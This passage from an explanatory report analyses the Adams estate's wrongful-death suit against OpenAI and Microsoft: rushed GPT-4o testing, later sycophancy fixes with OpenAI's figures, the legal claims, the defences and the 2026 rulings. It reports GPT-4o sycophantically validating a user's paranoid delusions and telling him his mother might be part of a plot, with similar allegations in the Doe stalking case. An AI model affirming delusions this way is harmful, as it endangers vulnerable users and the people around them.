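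**Shortened testing.** The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman learned Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024 and moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May. It says this compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and it quotes an unnamed employee: "We basically failed at the process." It also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, as admitting that the schedule was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

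There is good reason to think OpenAI rushed the testing, but less reason to think a slower schedule would have protected Adams. The preparedness team looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Almost a year after the launch, with no such deadline, OpenAI still had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. More weeks of testing in 2024 would have helped only if someone had used them to hold long conversations with the model while playing a deluded user. OpenAI had also released five major updates to GPT-4o by May 2025, so the model that answered Soelberg that summer differed from the one it had tested before the launch.

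### What OpenAI changed after the deaths

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, four days after the date the estate gives for the killing. Collins and colleagues reported that some of the changes were meant to reduce sycophancy. Users complained that the new model had lost too much of ChatGPT's personality, and Altman promised to bring some of it back. He said the company had held back some behaviours because "we were being careful with mental health issues", and suggested that it had since fixed the problem.

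These complaints put OpenAI under much the same pressure as the thumbs-up button had. Users were asking for a model they liked better, and the company had to work out whether they missed its warmth or its readiness to agree. In principle, a model can be warm without agreeing. That October, OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The reply acknowledges that he is frightened, then tells him that no aircraft or outside force can do that.

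OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports on an update to GPT-5. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, rating answers or advising the company. OpenAI also revised its published rules to make explicit that a model should avoid affirming "ungrounded beliefs" that may relate to mental distress. The estate says ChatGPT should have had a similar instruction all along.

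| What OpenAI measured | Who or what judged the answers | Updated GPT-5 compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired answers in difficult mental-health conversations | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% fewer |
| Undesired answers in difficult conversations about emotional reliance | Clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% fewer |
| Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in difficult mental-health conversations | Automated grader | Previous GPT-5 | 92%, up from 27% |
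| Answers meeting OpenAI's standard in difficult conversations about emotional reliance | Automated grader | Previous GPT-5 | 97%, up from 50% |
| Answers falling short in actual mental-health conversations | OpenAI's estimate | Previous GPT-5 | 65% fewer |

The 27% figure is for the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August, so replacing GPT-4o did not by itself bring ChatGPT up to the company's own standard. The 39% reduction is for the October update, not the August version. Any search for a fall in psychiatric emergencies among ChatGPT users should therefore examine October as well as August.

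The figures don't measure how often GPT-4o gave undesirable answers. A 39% cut could mean a fall from 80% of answers to 49%, or from 20% to 12%. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of their ratings, so what counts as a desirable answer is partly a matter of judgement.

OpenAI's report also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimates could be too high or too low, because a detector for something so rare will flag some healthy people and miss some ill ones. The report estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the groups overlap.

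All of these numbers come from OpenAI, which recruited the outside clinicians and wrote the definitions behind the scores. An independent test could run the same long conversations, with users who hold persecutory beliefs, through GPT-4o, both versions of GPT-5 and OpenAI's current models. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to testing future models before release for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide. It also cautioned that later results may not be comparable with earlier ones as its methods change.

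According to the Doe complaint, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025 and retired it in February 2026, about six months after Soelberg's death. In the meantime, the company began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The Doe complaint, filed by a woman who didn't have her ex-boyfriend's chat logs, nevertheless alleges that GPT-4o was still reinforcing his delusions about her in November 2025, two days after she had reported him to OpenAI.

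## The legal claims, the defence and the court rulings so far

The estate has brought seven legal claims. A jury could accept everything it says about how OpenAI built GPT-4o and still find for the company if those facts don't support any of the claims. Edelson's firm had already used the same seven for Adam Raine's parents in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), and the Soelberg estate later brought them in federal court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

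| Claim | What the estate must prove | A difficulty in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for design defect | ChatGPT is a product, and a defect in its design was a substantial factor in Adams's death | OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI knew of the danger, or could have known from the science of the time, and gave no adequate warning | A warning might have changed nothing |
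| Negligent design | OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have | OpenAI can deny that it owed a duty to someone who never used ChatGPT |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonable company would have given a warning | A warning might have changed nothing |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and cost the plaintiff money or property | Adams never used ChatGPT |
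| Wrongful death | A wrongful act caused the death, and the heirs suffered a loss | It needs one of the first four claims to succeed |
| Survival action | Adams had a claim of her own when she died | It needs one of the first four claims to succeed |

Under strict liability, a jury can hold a company responsible for a defective product no matter how careful the company was. For negligence claims, the jury judges the company's conduct, so those claims could survive even if a court decided that ChatGPT was not a product.

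The last three claims mainly affect what the estate can win. The wrongful death claim compensates the heirs for their own loss, while the survival action lets the estate pursue the claim Adams would have had if she had lived. California does not allow punitive damages for wrongful death, so the estate has to seek them through the survival action. The Unfair Competition Law allows only the return of money and court orders, not damages, so this claim is mostly a way to get the safeguards the estate wants.

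The warning claims look weaker than the design claims. An on-screen warning would have reached Soelberg, who had already asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy and believed its answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, the boy's mother alleged that she would have kept him off the app had she known its dangers. The judge let the claim proceed on that allegation, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). Adams had no such control over her 56-year-old son, although a public warning might have led her to leave the house or seek help.

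### Is ChatGPT a product?

OpenAI's filings in the coordinated proceeding describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees, the strict-liability claims could fail. Ayanian (2026), in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, thinks it is unclear whether those claims will apply to language models, because courts have typically viewed software as a service. But the case cited for that view is a 1984 tax dispute over programs on punched cards, which is a poor guide to injury claims.

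Newer rulings are split. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product", while a federal judge in the same state considered whether individual features of social media apps were products. The federal judge's approach would help the Adams estate, which could challenge ChatGPT's memory or missing safeguards without proving that the whole chatbot was a product.

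The judge in *Garcia*, Anne Conway, made a similar distinction in 2025. She treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Sycophancy is hard to classify this way because OpenAI's training produced the tendency, but Soelberg encountered it only through ChatGPT's words.

An older Connecticut case shows the risk for the estate. A mother sued the maker of the video game *Mortal Kombat*, alleging that it had inspired a player to stab her son. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed her product claim because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content. The estate can answer that ChatGPT generated messages for Soelberg about his own mother, whereas *Mortal Kombat* was not written for one player.

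### Two tests for a defective design

The California Supreme Court set out two ways of proving a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). One is the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. The Soelberg estate relies on this test to argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

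The court later limited this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Many jurors will have used a chatbot, which favours the estates. But OpenAI could argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model should answer someone with psychosis.

Under the other test, if the estate shows that the design caused the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

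One safeguard the estate says ChatGPT should have had is an instruction not to affirm unfounded beliefs that someone is trying to harm the user. The risk of death favours the estate, though the tiny chance of it for any one user favours OpenAI. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in October 2025 and continued to sell ChatGPT, which suggests that the safeguard was feasible and affordable. OpenAI could argue that it lacked the necessary methods that spring, but the Doe complaint alleges that under OpenAI's 2022 guidelines the chatbot was already supposed to push back on falsehoods.

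The drawbacks depend on what the safeguard does. Suppose that 560,000 of 800 million weekly users have delusions, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 504,000 people correctly and 799,000 wrongly. If a flag locked the account or alerted the police, those mistakes would be serious, especially for people who really are being stalked. If a flag only made ChatGPT explain why printers blink, the mistakes would do little harm.

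So milder safeguards are easier to defend under this test, but it is harder to show that they would have saved Adams.

The National Law Review raises another difficulty, which is that lawyers in design cases usually propose a specific alternative, but nobody can point to the line of code that made GPT-4o agree with Soelberg. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote that such systems are opaque in a way ordinary software is not. Comparing GPT-4o's answers with those of other models could avoid this problem, since it can show that another model responds differently without explaining why.

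### A crime between the product and the death

The product claims do not fail just because Adams never used ChatGPT. The California Supreme Court extended strict liability to injured bystanders in 1969, in a case about a car crash. Causation is harder to prove, because Soelberg's decision to kill her came between the chats and her death.

Under the California test that Ayanian cites, the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. It does not have to be the only cause, so Soelberg's illness does not rule out liability. But the estate loses if he would have killed his mother anyway.

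Under reasoning that a federal appeals court applied to California law in a 1995 drug case, the defect must have more than doubled the risk of the killing to count as its probable cause. If experts agreed that a man in Soelberg's condition had a 5% chance of killing his mother when using GPT-4o as it was, and a 2% chance if it had the missing safeguard, the defect would account for three in five such killings and would more likely than not be the cause of this one. If the chance with the safeguard were 4%, the defect would account for only one in five. Nobody has such figures for chatbots, so jurors would have to rely on the chats, Soelberg's history and expert opinion.

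OpenAI can also argue that the killing was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the company's conduct and the death. For this defence to succeed under California's standard jury instructions, OpenAI would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would commit this type of crime in the situation it had created.

California courts have ruled differently in two cases where a company was sued over a death caused by someone else's driving. In 1975 the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered prizes to listeners who found its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him had forced another car off the road, killing its driver. But in 2018 an appeals court rejected a suit against Apple by a family whose daughter died when a driver using the company's FaceTime video-calling app hit their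 car. The court thought the connection between the phone's design and the crash was too remote.

The Adams case has something in common with both the video-calling app case and the radio station case. ChatGPT wrote to Soelberg personally and told him that his mother might be part of a plot, which is more direct than supplying an app. But the radio station had invited people to race, and no public chat shows ChatGPT inviting Soelberg to hurt anyone.

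The estate can point to OpenAI's May 2025 warning that sycophancy raised mental-health concerns, and to its February 2025 rules, which mentioned "imminent real-world harm". It can also argue that violence is a foreseeable result of telling a paranoid man that someone in his house is his enemy. OpenAI can reply that most people with delusions never kill anyone, and that a general concern about mental health did not put it on notice of a murder.

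OpenAI's motion to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University suggests how it would argue this. The company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The allegations in the stalking case, if proven, would be stronger evidence of foreseeability. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and that a human reviewer restored it the next day, Bloomberg Government reported. She also alleges that she later sent the company a notice of abuse. OpenAI said it suspended the account in April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. Her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, includes a claim of negligent entrustment,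 or carelessly giving something dangerous to a person unfit to have it. The Adams estate has not brought that claim, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI had flagged Soelberg's account.

James Gates, who is suing over his alleged poisoning, also claims that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions about him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Such cases make it harder to argue now that violence against third parties is unforeseeable. But they cannot show what OpenAI should have foreseen in the summer of 2025 unless it already knew of similar incidents.

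### The claims against Altman and Microsoft

A chief executive is not liable for a company's wrongs simply because he runs it. The estate therefore relies on its allegation that Altman personally rushed the launch "with knowledge of insufficient safety testing", according to the complaint as quoted by Courthouse News.

Internal messages could prove or disprove that, but the estate would still have to connect the launch with chats a year later. If the documents showed that Altman decided to keep GPT-4o available after the April 2025 episode, that decision would be more closely connected to the harm.

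The estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release and "directly benefited from GPT-4o's commercialization". Carrier Management noted that OpenAI, in its safety report for GPT-4o, thanked Microsoft's teams for "their partnership on safe deployment". This confirms that Microsoft was involved, but not that it could have stopped the launch or knew the testing was inadequate.

*Garcia* is a partial model for the estate's case against Microsoft. Judge Conway let claims proceed against Google, which the mother accused of supplying technology for Character.AI and helping to integrate it. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, because the mother alleged that Google knew of the dangers from its own research and gave substantial help. Profit alone would not have supported that claim. The Adams estate would need similar evidence of what Microsoft knew and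 did.

No published account describes an answer from Microsoft in court, and it was not among the defendants who filed a brief supporting coordination in early 2026. It probably remains a defendant, since MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) still described the litigation in August 2026 as against OpenAI and Microsoft. This is not conclusive, because at least one other ChatGPT suit also names Microsoft, according to Redmond's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (2026).

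### How OpenAI has defended itself

OpenAI's December 2025 statement did not address the allegations, and since then the company has mostly argued about where and how the cases should proceed. Published accounts do not mention OpenAI filing an answer to the Adams complaint or a demurrer (a request to dismiss a claim because it would fail even if the alleged facts were true).

The Raine case gives a better idea of OpenAI's likely defence. In that case, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, blamed his misuse of the chatbot and pointed to its terms of use. The terms would be less useful against Adams's estate, because she never agreed to them. Blaming Soelberg would still help OpenAI, both in disputing causation and in reducing any compensation it owes. In California, a defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation for non-financial losses,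 such as the loss of companionship. If jurors found OpenAI 20% responsible and Soelberg 80%, the heirs could recover only a fifth of that compensation from OpenAI on the negligence claims.

OpenAI may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. The law fits this case poorly because OpenAI's own model generated the replies, although the company could argue that Soelberg supplied many of the ideas.

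Free speech is a more serious defence. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive what its chatbot wrote. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her ruling. In the Florida State litigation, a victim's widow has since argued that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

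### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is responsible for Adams's death, according to the public record. The rulings so far are about procedure.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve California cases, including those of Adams and Raine. OpenAI and Altman supported coordination and both sets of Edelson's clients opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, probably because it included one that the judge left out because of a problem with notice.

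The lawyers seeking coordination petitioned for it in November 2025, before the Adams estate sued. They argued that the cases involved the same product and that OpenAI would raise the same defences in all of them. Those arguments apply less to the Adams case, the only one of the twelve over a killing by a user. The estate shares the evidence about GPT-4o's design with the other plaintiffs, but only the estate has to address Soelberg's crime.

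Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned. During the pause, the parties could not file discovery motions or keep arguing over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, but they still had to try to resolve existing evidence disputes between themselves.

In March, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Soelberg estate suit while the state litigation went ahead. It argued that two cases would waste court resources and produce piecemeal litigation, according to *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (Mealey's, 2026). It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, which lets federal judges defer to parallel state cases in exceptional circumstances.

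Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request on 13 April. He wrote that OpenAI had "repeatedly" misstated the law by treating a power to defer as a duty. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that he also rejected the company's claims of forum shopping and double recovery.

Seeborg reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused Adams's death by encouraging violence is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging self-harm. OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks might also differ. This reasoning allowed the Soelberg estate's suit to continue, but it also points to a problem for Adams's estate, because much of the evidence from the Raine case is about self-harm and does not prove that OpenAI should have expected violence against others.

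The state litigation has kept growing. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last years. The Lanier Law Firm said in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* that 19 suits had been formally coordinated.

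By August the cases had a trial judge, Ethan Schulman, who appointed four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay". As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a trial date or settlement in the Adams case, or of a ruling on whether the complaint was legally sufficient.
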